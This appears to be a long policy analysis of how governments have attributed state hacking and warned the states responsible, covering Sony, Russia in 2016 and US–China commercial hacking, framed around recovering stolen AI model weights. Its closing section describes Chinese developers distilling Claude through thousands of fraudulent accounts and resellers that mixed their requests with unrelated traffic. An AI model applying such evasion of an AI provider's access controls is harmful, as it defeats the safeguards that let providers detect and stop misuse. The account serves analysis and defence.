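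The FBI said that the malware used against Sony resembled earlier North Korean programs and contained internet addresses linked to North Korea. It said it could not share all its evidence because it had to protect sensitive sources and methods. Several security experts were unconvinced. Marc Rogers of the internet company CloudFlare pointed out that hackers reuse each other's code and that some of the addresses belonged to relays anyone could have used. Norse, a security firm, suspected a former Sony employee. These were reasonable objections to the published evidence, and the forged clues at the 2018 Olympics later showed how misleading such evidence can be.

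On 20 December North Korea denied responsibility, proposed a joint investigation, and threatened "serious consequences" if the United States declined. The White House replied that if North Korea wanted to help, it could admit its guilt and compensate Sony.

The refusal made sense because a real joint investigation would have required the Americans to show their evidence to the government they were accusing, while North Korea could choose which of its own records to produce. The offer was also very weak evidence of whether North Korea was guilty, since it risked nothing by making it. The White House could have tested the offer by asking for a particular set of records, but even that request would have revealed which of North Korea's connections the Americans had noticed.

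The Americans then revealed more. In January 2015 FBI director James Comey said that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their location and connected from internet addresses that only North Koreans used. Later that month David Sanger and Martin Fackler reported in the New York Times that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, and that what it saw there had helped persuade President Barack Obama that North Korea was responsible. The government had put up with weeks of doubt to protect this access, which the press then revealed. The doubts may have encouraged the reporting, because a very confident accusation with little public evidence makes people ask what the accuser is holding back, and North Korean security officers could have asked the same question in December.

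The Americans built a public case without North Korea's help. In 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony attack and several others. Investigators had searched about 1,000 email and social media accounts and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries. This took almost four years, which is acceptable for a prosecution but would be too slow for recovering stolen model weights.

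### How much does the reply prove?

Suppose that, in the invented case, A asks B for help on 20 March and B refuses. At that point the server match has left A 77 per cent sure that B's government is responsible, and the intercept has not yet arrived. How much A can learn from the refusal depends on how often an innocent B would also refuse, though A's officials will be tempted to treat it as confirmation.

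Suppose a guilty B would refuse 90 per cent of the time and an innocent B 60 per cent. An innocent B might dislike foreigners looking at its networks, suspect that A wants an excuse for sanctions, or be protecting a useful gang. Bayes' rule gives

(0.77 × 0.9) / (0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.6) ≈ 0.83.

B's refusal raises A's suspicion only from 77 to 83 per cent, because a guilty B is just one and a half times as likely to refuse as an innocent one. If A had first accused B in public, as Estonia accused Russia, an innocent B might refuse 85 per cent of the time, so a refusal would raise A's suspicion only to 78 per cent.

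A would learn more from other replies. The table shows three kinds of reply B might give if it doesn't refuse at the start, again with invented figures.

| B's reply | Chance if B's government is guilty | Chance if it is innocent | A's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90% | 60% | 83% |
| Sends records that A can't check | 5% | 14% | 54% |
| Helps, then stops when the trail reaches a government server | 4% | 1% | 93% |
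| Sends records that match details A held back | 1% | 25% | 12% |

A guilty B would rarely hand over genuine records, so receiving them is strong evidence of innocence. A can test whether records are genuine by leaving something out of its request. A's logs show four nights of transfers. If A mentions only three and B's police send records that include the fourth, the records are probably real. They may also show the two earlier nights that the laboratory missed. The American in Moscow who asked to see a date he remembered was making the same kind of check. The check isn't perfect, since a guilty B knows about all six nights and could send partly genuine records to seem helpful, or change only the part that shows where the files went.

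A sudden stop would be revealing in the other direction, but on these figures A would see one only about 3 per cent of the time. About five times in six, A would get a plain refusal, which is the reply that changes its estimate least.

A can make a refusal more informative by asking for something that an innocent B could easily give. B's police might not let foreign investigators into a data centre, but they could order the hosting company not to delete anything for 30 days. If an innocent B would refuse this only 20 per cent of the time and a guilty B 70 per cent, a refusal would raise A's suspicion to 92 per cent. But a guilty B may agree and then let the records disappear. If a guilty B would refuse only 30 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise A's suspicion to only 83 per cent.

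B might also reveal something by accident. If it refused to investigate but complained about accusations over "six nights" of copying, A would want to know where that number came from. Knowing the number would mean much less if B's police had already examined the servers, because they could have counted the nights themselves.

A's analysts should write down how likely they think each reply is before it arrives, because afterwards they can easily read any reply as a sign of guilt. They might take a refusal to mean that B is hiding something, and an offer of help to mean that B is trying to find out what A knows. An analyst who would treat either reply as proof of guilt learns nothing from the one B gives.

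## Did the private warnings to Russia in 2016 work?

In 2016 the United States told Russia at least five times that it knew about its interference in the presidential election and wanted it to stop. This is the best-documented case of a government repeatedly warning the state it held responsible. The fullest account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose third volume draws on interviews with the senior officials involved. Those officials believed the warnings had worked. The committee found that much of the interference continued and that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" what Russia did.

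Hackers from the GRU, Russian military intelligence, had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party. American officials had at first thought the break-in was ordinary espionage. In mid-June stolen documents began to appear online, posted under invented names, and on 22 July the website WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the party's emails.

In early August, a CIA courier brought an envelope to the White House for President Barack Obama and three aides, according to *Obama's secret struggle to punish Russia for Vladimir Putin's election assault*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted by The Press Democrat. The report inside, which drew on sources deep in the Russian government, said that President Vladimir Putin had given specific instructions to damage the Democratic candidate, Hillary Clinton, and help elect Donald Trump. The best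 evidence of who was responsible was therefore also the riskiest for Washington to hint at, because doing so could expose those sources.

### Five warnings in three months

Secretary of State John Kerry gave the first warning on 26 July, to Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. Censors blacked out the committee's account of it, but five Republican senators summarised it in an appendix. Kerry said that interference in American elections was serious and put relations between the two countries at risk. The uncensored text doesn't mention Kerry presenting any evidence or Lavrov replying. Kerry did not join the small group discussing the CIA's most sensitive intelligence until September, so he probably had little of it to reveal.

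On 4 August CIA director John Brennan warned Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's FSB, during a call already scheduled about Syria and terrorism. He said that continued Russian interference would destroy any near-term prospect of better relations. According to *Facing a Russian Cyber Attack, Obama Officials Struggled To Respond* (Miller, 2017), Brennan also recalled telling Bortnikov that Americans would be outraged whichever candidate they supported. Bortnikov denied the interference and accused Washington of doing the same in Russian elections. When Brennan repeated the warning, Bortnikov denied it again but promised to tell Putin. Brennan usually heard back from Putin within an hour when he sent a message this way, but this time he never did.

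Brennan says he told Bortnikov that "if they were doing this", it would be a grave mistake. The "if" let him warn Bortnikov without showing how much the CIA knew. The suspicion can't have surprised Bortnikov, since the press was already reporting a growing consensus that Russia had hacked the Democrats.

Obama gave the third warning to Putin himself on 5 September, at the G20 summit in Hangzhou, China, with only their interpreters present. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said the aim was to tell Putin "that we knew what he was doing, that it needs to stop". Obama warned of serious consequences if Russia went beyond what it had already done, but deliberately left them vague to suggest that he had a range of options. Putin denied everything and complained about American interference in Russia's politics. Rice called the denial "energetic" and "non-substantive".

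This message put the CIA's sources at more risk than Brennan's did, because it blamed Putin personally and they had reported on his own orders. But Putin couldn't tell from the accusation alone whether Obama had a source or was making a sensible assumption. Brennan told Miller that anything so disruptive would need a "head nod" from Putin, and an outsider with no secret intelligence could have reasoned the same way.

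On 7 October, just before the US government publicly blamed Russia, Rice called the Russian ambassador, Sergey Kislyak, to her office. She gave him a spoken warning and a written message from Obama to Putin that was more specific about the consequences. They would be "powerfully impactful to their economy" and far exceed anything Putin had seen. About a week later Kislyak returned with a reply that Rice called "denial and obfuscation". Its only notable part was a reminder that Russia remained a nuclear power.

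Russia answered differently in public. Asked whether Moscow rejected the accusation, Lavrov told CNN that "we did not deny this—they did not prove it" (Fortune, 2016). Washington had published its conclusion but almost none of its evidence, and Lavrov took advantage of that.

### The cyber hotline

The fifth warning went out on 31 October, eight days before the election, over a channel that the two governments had created for cyber incidents. Obama and Putin had agreed on it in June 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland. The agreement had three parts:

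- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malware and other threats that seemed to come from each other's territory.
- Officials could send urgent enquiries about such incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had linked Washington and Moscow since 1988.
- The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a direct voice line for managing a crisis.

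The cybersecurity link used to warn Russia was meant to stop either side from mistaking an incident for a deliberate attack, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016). The link resembled the AI channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026, but explicitly covered incidents that appeared to come from the other country. The article still describes it as an odd choice for warning a government that Washington had already accused.

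Rice's practical reason for using the hotline was to answer Russia's frequent objection that the Americans had not raised such matters through the official channels. She thought Obama had already delivered the real warning in September. Another official saw more significance in the choice, saying that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging", according to Lawfare.

The first hotline message drew on the public statement of 7 October and raised the scanning of state election systems. The Americans then sent technical information about the malicious activity. Benton Institute's *Russian Cyber Hacks on US Electoral System Far Wider Than Previously Known*, a summary of a Bloomberg story, refers to an offer of detailed documents on Russia's role. This warning is the only one of the five known to have come with evidence. The evidence was probably fairly safe to share, because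 the Americans had already said publicly on 7 October that most of the scanning came from servers operated by a Russian company.

The Senate Intelligence Committee counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, only three of them substantive. Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it. The Americans could learn as little from this response as from Moscow's denials over Moonlight Maze.

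The exchange did not stay private. In November the White House confirmed that it had contacted Russia on 31 October, according to CyberScoop's *Washington believes they stopped Russian hackers with a press release*. In December officials leaked some of the wording to NBC News. NBC Philadelphia quoted the line "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace". The message went on to promise to hold Russia to those standards.

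A senior intelligence official also told NBC that the message was "muddled". The emptywheel post *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) treated the leak as alarming. According to its full title, Russia then cut back communications with the United States. Relations were bad enough by then that Moscow may have had other reasons for doing so. But a government has less reason to be candid in private replies if it expects them to reach the press.

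### Why the public accusation waited until October

The US government had the CIA's report on Putin by early August but did not publicly blame Russia for another two months, partly because the intelligence agencies had to agree on a conclusion they could hold with high confidence. Rice said this took longer than she had hoped. Her deputy, Avril Haines, wanted the statement to be "absolutely solid", because withdrawing any of it during an election would have been disastrous for its credibility. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said that differences in how the agencies expressed confidence often slowed such announcements.

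The agencies were confident that the Russian government had directed the email thefts. They declined to blame it for the scanning of state election systems, even though they had traced most of the scanning to a Russian company's servers.

Politics also caused delay. Obama was campaigning for Clinton, while Trump was telling his supporters that the election would be rigged. Officials feared that accusing Russia would look partisan and would serve Russia's aims by making voters doubt the result. They hoped that a joint statement by both parties in Congress would solve the problem, and on 8 September they briefed the congressional leaders.

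Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, recalled that the Republican Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, told the security officials to be careful that they weren't being used. Senator Richard Burr, who was also there, remembered McConnell asking whether a letter from Congress would itself help Russia spread doubt. In the letter they finally signed on 28 September, congressional leaders warned state officials about "malefactors" but did not mention Russia.

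The intelligence agencies' statement came out at about 3.30 in the afternoon of 7 October, and within about an hour it was competing for attention with two other election stories. At 4.03 the Washington Post published a recording of Trump making crude remarks about women. About 30 minutes later WikiLeaks began releasing emails from John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman.

### What secrecy cost the response

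To protect the CIA's sources, the White House shared their intelligence with very few people. Brennan kept it out of the president's daily briefing and told his colleagues much of it in person. The first meetings on how to respond excluded the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, who joined in early September. Neither the National Security Council's senior director for Russia nor Daniel saw the sensitive intelligence until after the election, even though the 2013 agreement made Daniel the American official who would speak to Moscow in a cyber crisis.

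Daniel's team had been preparing possible responses since June. In late August, Rice learned that he had sent a list of them to many people who she thought should not have seen it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2019), a transcript of June 2018 testimony, records that Daniel then told his staff to stand down and that one of his deputies asked why. Daniel testified that a smaller group continued to work on responses while his own team turned to protecting the election.

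The committee called the secrecy understandable but found that it limited the government's ability to prepare anything complicated. Sanctions may be an example. In the autumn, officials concluded that a 2015 power to punish foreign hackers did not, as written, cover the election hacking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House is scrambling for a way to punish Russian hackers*. Obama amended it on 29 December. If Treasury officials had joined the discussions in August, they might have found the gap in time to fix it before the vote.

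An intelligence service would count these delays as a disadvantage of keeping a source, and a gain/loss assessment should include them. Nothing on the public record suggests that the five warnings exposed the CIA's sources. The Post's 2017 investigation, which the FSB presumably read, gave the clearest public hint about them when it said that the report on Putin came from deep inside the Russian government.

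### What Russia did next

Obama's officials thought Russia had done little more after the warnings. Rice said they saw no sign before the election that it had stolen more material or falsified any. Haines believed that Obama's message had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that Russian activity seemed to have "curtailed", CyberScoop reported.

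Later evidence showed that much of the Russian interference had continued. In October GRU hackers visited county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida to look for weaknesses. A few days before the election they sent more than 100 emails to Florida election officials and organisations, with malware made to look as if it came from a supplier of election equipment. WikiLeaks kept publishing Podesta's emails and released another batch of Democratic Party emails on 6 November. Russians posing as Americans organised rallies in Florida and Pennsylvania and spread accusations of voter fraud on Twitter.

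Rice did not consider the leaks a failure of the warnings, because Russia already had the emails. As she put it, "The horse had left the barn." This is partly fair, because by August, according to Obama's defenders, it was too late to stop the emails from reaching WikiLeaks, and Moscow may not have been able to stop their publication. But her argument does not apply to the emails to Florida, because the GRU began that operation nearly two months after Obama spoke to Putin.

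Victoria Nuland, who ran European affairs at the State Department, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Russia was generally a little less active in September, then resumed in full force by mid-October. Daniel thought the warnings had led Russia to shift some of its effort from state voting systems to influencing voters. If he was right, the warnings changed Russia's methods without stopping the campaign. But Russia had other reasons to put more effort into propaganda as the vote approached, and Nuland suggested that by late October it may have begun to think Trump could win. Both said the effect of the warnings was essentially unknowable.

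The Americans also could not complain in detail about activity they did not yet understand. Daniel said the government did not grasp the full scale of the Russian social media operation until well into 2017. If the warnings dealt only with hacking and leaks, Putin's officials could have inferred that the social media operation had gone unnoticed, much as B could from A's silence about the second laboratory. No public evidence shows whether they drew that inference.

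### What a quiet election day can prove

The attack officials feared most, sabotage of the voting itself, did not happen. It is much less clear whether Russia ever meant to attempt it. Rice said only that Russia had been "in a position to do more". emptywheel (2016) quotes a November 2016 White House statement that officials did not know whether Russia had planned anything for election day or "if they were deterred".

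Without knowing the plan, nobody can say how much the quiet proves. Suppose an official starts out thinking it equally likely that the warnings would stop any planned sabotage and that they would have no effect. If there was a 20 per cent chance that Russia had planned sabotage, a quiet day would have been 80 per cent likely even if the warnings were useless. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56.

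A quiet election day should raise the official's confidence in the warnings only from 50 to 56 per cent. If the chance of planned sabotage was 80 per cent, the same quiet day would raise that confidence from 50 to 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but they help explain why people who feared the worst found the result so reassuring.

Other factors might also have discouraged sabotage. By 10 October, 33 states had asked the Department of Homeland Security for help protecting their election systems, and the public accusation had made an attack politically riskier. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, doubted that anyone had deterred Russia, because its hacking was mostly complete. He said strong private warnings were not enough to deter.

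### A threat without a stated price

The intelligence official who called the hotline message "muddled" complained that it contained no clear line and no stated consequence. The leaked wording supports this, since a promise to hold Russia to international law is vague. NBC Philadelphia reported that at least one of Obama's senior advisers had wanted him to tell Putin that the United States would treat interference with the vote as an act of war.

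The criticism is less convincing when applied to all five warnings. The written message of 7 October threatened severe economic damage, although the public record does not show whether it named particular sanctions. Officials also had reasons to be vague earlier, because they had not finished preparing their options and a precise threat might have provoked Russia into using whatever access it had to the voting systems.

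A worse problem was that Obama had threatened consequences if Russia went further, but Washington could not tell when it had. Rice said that the United States would have responded if it had detected new intrusions. Russia did go further, in Florida, for example, but she and her colleagues did not detect it at the time. The five Republican senators found it "baffling" that the administration had not searched harder for evidence that its warnings had worked. They had a partisan interest in criticising Obama, but Nuland, who had served under him, made a related complaint. She testified that the Kremlin watches "what we do more than what we say", and that it had probably expected some action and seen none.

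Obama punished Russia on 29 December by expelling 35 Russian officials, closing two Russian compounds and imposing sanctions on nine Russian organisations and individuals. This was not entirely a response to the election, because the State Department linked the expulsions to Russia's harassment of American diplomats. People who had helped design the sanctions later called their effect largely symbolic. "I feel like we sort of choked," a former senior official told the Post, according to Fox 13 Now's *Obama admin 'choked' on Russia, former official says* (2017).

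Any earlier threat would also have had to remain in force after a change of government. Christina Segal-Knowles, an economic official on the National Security Council, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that sanctions depend on psychology, and that in December the administration could not promise what the next one would do. Putin knew throughout the autumn that Obama would leave office in January, and the candidate Putin was helping might then decide whether any sanctions lasted.

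## Did confronting China over commercial hacking reduce the theft?

The American campaign against Chinese commercial hacking is the closest precedent for confronting a state over stolen model weights. Between 2012 and 2015, American officials accused the Chinese army of copying secrets from American companies, first in private, then in a criminal indictment, and finally with a threat of sanctions. In September 2015, China promised not to steal for commercial gain. Break-ins by Chinese groups fell sharply in those years, but the decline began more than a year before the promise, and experts disagree about what caused it.

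### From private complaint to public promise

The Washington Post's *Indictment of PLA hackers is part of broad U.S. strategy* describes a four-hour meeting in Beijing in 2012 between two senior U.S. officials, one from the State Department and one from the Pentagon, and their Chinese counterparts. The Americans presented case studies of three companies that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had hacked, detailing what it had taken, when and how. They revealed about as much as A would in the technical draft of the invented case. The Chinese officials were outraged and denied everything. The U.S. government then decided to raise the subject at every high-level meeting.

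The pressure became more public in 2013. In February the Department of Homeland Security gave companies internet addresses linked to the Chinese army's hackers, just as Mandiant published its APT1 report. In March Tom Donilon, President Obama's national security adviser, called on China in a speech to investigate the hacking and stop it. In June Obama raised it with Xi Jinping at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and China agreed to regular talks on cybersecurity. Two days before that meeting, the press began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. As one American defence official put it, Chinese officials could now answer any complaint by calling the United States the king of hacking.

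On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese officers. Its officials said they brought the charges because the talks had made little progress. China's Foreign Ministry called the charges fictitious. China also delivered a demarche to the American ambassador and left the working group on cybersecurity, according to Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment*. Washington therefore lost its main private channel on the subject as a result of the public accusation.

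In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, the same order that later proved too narrow for Russia's election hacking. At the end of August the press reported that his administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Xi had already sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's top security official, to Washington to discuss hacking. The two presidents announced an agreement on 25 September, when Xi visited the White House.

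### What the two presidents agreed

Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* notes that the two sides also agreed to give timely answers to requests for information and help about malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well each side had answered, and officials could use a hotline to escalate stalled requests.

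This arrangement was fuller than anything published so far about the AI channel, and it explicitly covered requests to a government about activity on its own territory. But the Chinese agencies taking part included the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service that American prosecutors later linked to much of the hacking, so a complaint about the ministry could go to a meeting it attended.

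China soon gave an example of cooperation. In December 2015 its state news agency reported arrests over the theft of some 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials had suspected the Chinese state of the theft. *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace* (Mattis, 2015) raised the possibility that those arrested were scapegoats, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether they were.

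The main promise was also hard to check because it depended on why the material was stolen. In April 2016 Michael Rogers, director of the National Security Agency, told the Senate that Chinese hacking had continued at a lower level. He did not know whether the Chinese government was passing stolen material to companies. To find out, the Americans would have had to trace the files after they reached China. The law firm Akin Gump also points out that proving a violation could compromise the intelligence used as evidence.

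### What the indictment gave away

The five officers belonged to Unit 61398, which Mandiant had already named. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), accuses them of hacking or helping to hack five companies and a trade union. The hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes of data from Westinghouse, which was building nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state company. The data included designs for pipes and emails about Westinghouse's negotiating strategy.

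The indictment runs to 56 pages and includes the officers' photographs, their online aliases and the unit's street address in Shanghai. It dates individual break-ins and lists the malicious files and internet domains involved. It also records that someone in the group changed the registration details of several domains on 20 February 2013, two days after Mandiant's report. In April 2014, weeks before the charges, someone created a new domain and pointed it at an address in Germany. From these later entries, the unit could infer that American investigators had still been able to follow some of its work after Mandiant exposed it.

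Keitner quotes Rid and Buchanan's judgment that the indictment was "exceptionally detailed" but revealed little of the technical evidence for attribution. It described what the officers did much more fully than how investigators identified them.

Three days after the announcement, John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, explained part of the reason in Brookings' *Tackling Emergency National Security Threats Through Law Enforcement* (2014). An intelligence agency may need to know only which country is responsible, but a prosecutor must prove that a particular person committed a particular crime. So from 2012, specially trained prosecutors routinely reviewed the FBI's intelligence and investigative files for cases they could take to court. Carlin said that such cases involved "difficult decisions" about protecting sources and methods, but he did not describe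 those decisions.

To build the case, David Hickton, the federal prosecutor in Pittsburgh, reportedly had one team collect evidence from the victims and another identify the hackers.

McNeil (2016), in *How Steel City Became the Front Line in America's Cyberwar*, adds that intelligence analysts helped to identify the hackers. Much of the hacking had passed through computers in the United States, including the victims' own networks and a relay in Kansas, where the FBI could obtain records using ordinary legal powers. Secret intelligence could therefore have guided the investigators without appearing in the indictment, much as Britain used the Mexican copy of the Zimmermann telegram.

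Even so, the disclosures probably had a drawback. The Washington Free Beacon's *Indictment of China Military Hackers Reveals New Details of Cyber Attack Methods* describes the FBI's methods in this case as unlikely to be useful again. It also reports that Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon policymaker, predicted the disclosures would frighten the army's hackers for a few months.

The hacked companies needed persuading too. In CyberWire's *10 years on* (2024), Hickton recalled spending about a thousand hours with their executives and boards, who worried about their business and further attacks. He feared that China might seize American companies or imprison Americans. An AI company with customers or staff in China would have similar reasons to want a theft kept quiet.

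China had earlier challenged the United States to produce evidence that could stand up in court. When prosecutors said they had it, China denied the accusation just as firmly.

### FireEye's count

The best-known evidence that the hacking declined comes from FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. Its 2016 report *Redline Drawn* examined 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, FireEye identified 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries.

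FireEye showed the monthly figures in a graph. The table combines readings from MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and China Digital Times (2016), which quoted the Washington Post.

| Month | Active compromises | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 | China Digital Times |
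| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | FCW |

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, soon after the indictment and more than a year before the agreement. It saw a further drop before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. Reports that China was keeping its promise therefore overstated the agreement's effect. Segal (2016) objected at the time in *Cyber Week in Review* that FireEye's findings did not prove the deal was working.

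The monthly figures in FireEye's graph must count a break-in in every month that it remained active, because FireEye found only 262 compromises in about 40 months, or fewer than seven new ones a month. Press accounts often misread the figures as numbers of new attacks. If hackers entered seven networks a month and stayed ten months in each, about 70 break-ins would be active at any time. If victims began to remove the hackers after two months, the figure would drop to 14, even though the hackers were breaking in just as often.

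Faster detection is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the number of active groups also fell. A FireEye analyst told FCW that the company had tracked about 60 to 70 groups in 2013. From September 2015 to June 2016, it saw only 13 break into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Rogers and CIA director John Brennan also reported less Chinese hacking, and their agencies had sources that FireEye lacked.

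FireEye had little commercial reason to invent a decline. When it announced job cuts in August 2016, its executives blamed the fall in Chinese activity. But its data covered only its customers and the incidents it investigated, and it often didn't know which files the hackers had taken. The count therefore measures break-ins by Chinese groups, not thefts for Chinese companies.

### Why did the break-ins fall?

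American pressure is one explanation for the decline in theft. Officials told The Washington Post that China's army had cut back its commercial theft after the U.S. indictment and had not substantially resumed it (*Following U.S. indictments, China shifts commercial hacking away from military*, 2015). The timing fits, but other changes in China could also have reduced the theft.

A FireEye manager suggested that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces had caused an "administrative lull". The main change came on 31 December 2015, when China put its military hackers under a new Strategic Support Force, but most of the decline had already happened by then. The reorganisation therefore better explains why activity stayed low than why it first fell, although Xi had begun to centralise control over cyber policy in early 2014.

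The campaign against corruption may have mattered more. Some army hackers seem to have been working for companies on the side. The indictment alleges that one state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a more modern and less corrupt army. The campaign had begun by early 2013, well before the decline, but it reached many senior officers only later. Sixteen of them came under investigation in January 2015.

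If Lewis is right, the American complaints could still have helped by showing Xi what his officers were doing. Mattis notes that Washington never blamed China's leaders personally, so those leaders could treat the hacking as the work of "bad apples" and stop it without admitting anything. A government reporting stolen model weights could likewise avoid blaming the rival state's leaders personally.

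The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, imagined Beijing telling them to keep stealing what was worth stealing, but less obviously. FireEye's evidence is mixed. After a report exposed one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group developed replacements, some of them designed to avoid detection. Another group changed nothing for two years. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods, but it would have been least likely to notice the groups that hid best.

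Some hackers also moved to other targets. One group that had broken into several American organisations apparently stopped doing so after 2014 and then hacked victims in Taiwan, India and Japan. It continued to use American servers.

One explanation is that China moved the work from the army to the Ministry of State Security. Mattis called this the worst case because the ministry was better at avoiding exposure and could use contractors whom Beijing could disown. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, said the ministry's hackers had always been technically better than the army's, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ indictment spotlights China's civilian intel agency*. Such a move would look like a decline in theft for as long as the ministry's hackers stayed hidden.

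These explanations can all be partly true. The indictment probably helped reduce the army's commercial hacking, since the timing and the officials' accounts support this. It is much less certain that China as a whole stole less.

### The accusations of 2018

In October 2017 the two governments said they would continue to carry out the 2015 agreement. The following month, American prosecutors charged three people connected with Boyusec, a Chinese company that Hickton described as a front for the Ministry of State Security. His office had begun that investigation while the army seemed to be complying with the agreement.

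In December 2018 prosecutors brought more charges, accusing two men of working with the ministry in a campaign that breached more than 45 organisations in 12 American states, according to Courthouse News Service (2018). Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity violated China's commitment. Geller, who reported the charges for Politico, wrote that the agreement was dead.

The charges are good evidence that commercial theft continued after 2015, but they can't show whether there was more or less of it than in 2013, because prosecutors often bring cases years after the event. Most of the incidents described in the American trade investigation of 2018, which the Trump administration used to justify tariffs, dated from before 2015, according to The Strategist.

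In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment described two camps. The law professor Jack Goldsmith and his co-author Robert Williams argued that the indictments had failed, because the theft had not stopped. Carlin defended charges as one of several tools that together could disrupt and deter hackers. They were partly judging different things, since a policy can reduce theft for a few years without ending it. Hickton said only that most commentators believed the agreement "basically held" for a period of time.

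Relations between the two countries also worsened sharply in 2018, which gave China less reason to keep its promise about hacking. The agreement might therefore have weakened even if the earlier pressure had worked.

Later cases show that Chinese hacking remained a serious problem. Axios' *U.S. indicts Chinese hackers in sweeping cyber espionage case* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the United States charged people linked to the hacking group Silk Typhoon and the contractor I-Soon. In 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei to the United States, where prosecutors accuse him of hacking for the Chinese state during the COVID-19 pandemic. FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026) describes a marked increase in Chinese operations around the time of his case. But both cases include espionage that the 2015 promise did not cover.

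### What the private complaints and the threat each achieved

The private complaints did not visibly reduce the hacking. FireEye's count was above 60 in February 2013, after the Beijing meeting. It reached a peak three months after Sunnylands and was above 70 in April 2014, after two years of complaints. The count might have risen further without the talks, but nobody involved seems to have thought the talks were working.

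They did produce the working group, though China later left it. They also gave the Americans time to explain the distinction they wanted China to accept between spying for national security and stealing for companies. Chinese officials rejected that distinction for years, but Xi accepted it in the 2015 agreement. By the time Obama threatened sanctions, Beijing knew fairly precisely what he wanted it to stop, whereas the threat Putin received in 2016 was much vaguer.

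The threat of sanctions is the most likely cause of the promise, which came less than a month after the press reported the threat. The threat came too late to have started the decline in hacking, which began in 2014, but it may have contributed to the steep drop in the summer of 2015. That drop was probably more than good behaviour for Xi's visit, because activity stayed low for at least eight months after he went home. But the threat followed an indictment that had already shown Beijing that Washington was willing to act, so nobody can say whether the same threat would have worked in 2012, before the indictment.

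Even on the most favourable reading, this case is discouraging for a government trying to recover stolen weights. The pressure took more than three years to produce a promise, and it was meant to prevent future thefts, not to recover what the hackers had already copied. The promise also covered only theft meant to help companies. A state agency that stole a frontier model to find flaws in foreign networks could say that it was spying for national security, which the United States had insisted throughout was different from commercial theft.

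## How have AI theft and AI-run attacks been raised with China so far?

American complaints to China about AI have mostly concerned distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026 American companies accused several Chinese developers of it, and the US government sent Beijing a formal protest about two months later. In a separate case in 2025, spies used an American model to attack about 30 organisations, which is closer to the kind of AI-run attack a government might one day have to report. In both cases, an AI company found the activity on its own service and published an account of it.

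### The companies accuse first

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

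A single request could look harmless. The post's example asks Claude to act as a data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence by matching internet addresses, infrastructure and the data attached to requests. It had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But it published no names, accounts or addresses, so outsiders cannot verify most of the attribution. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip sales to China.

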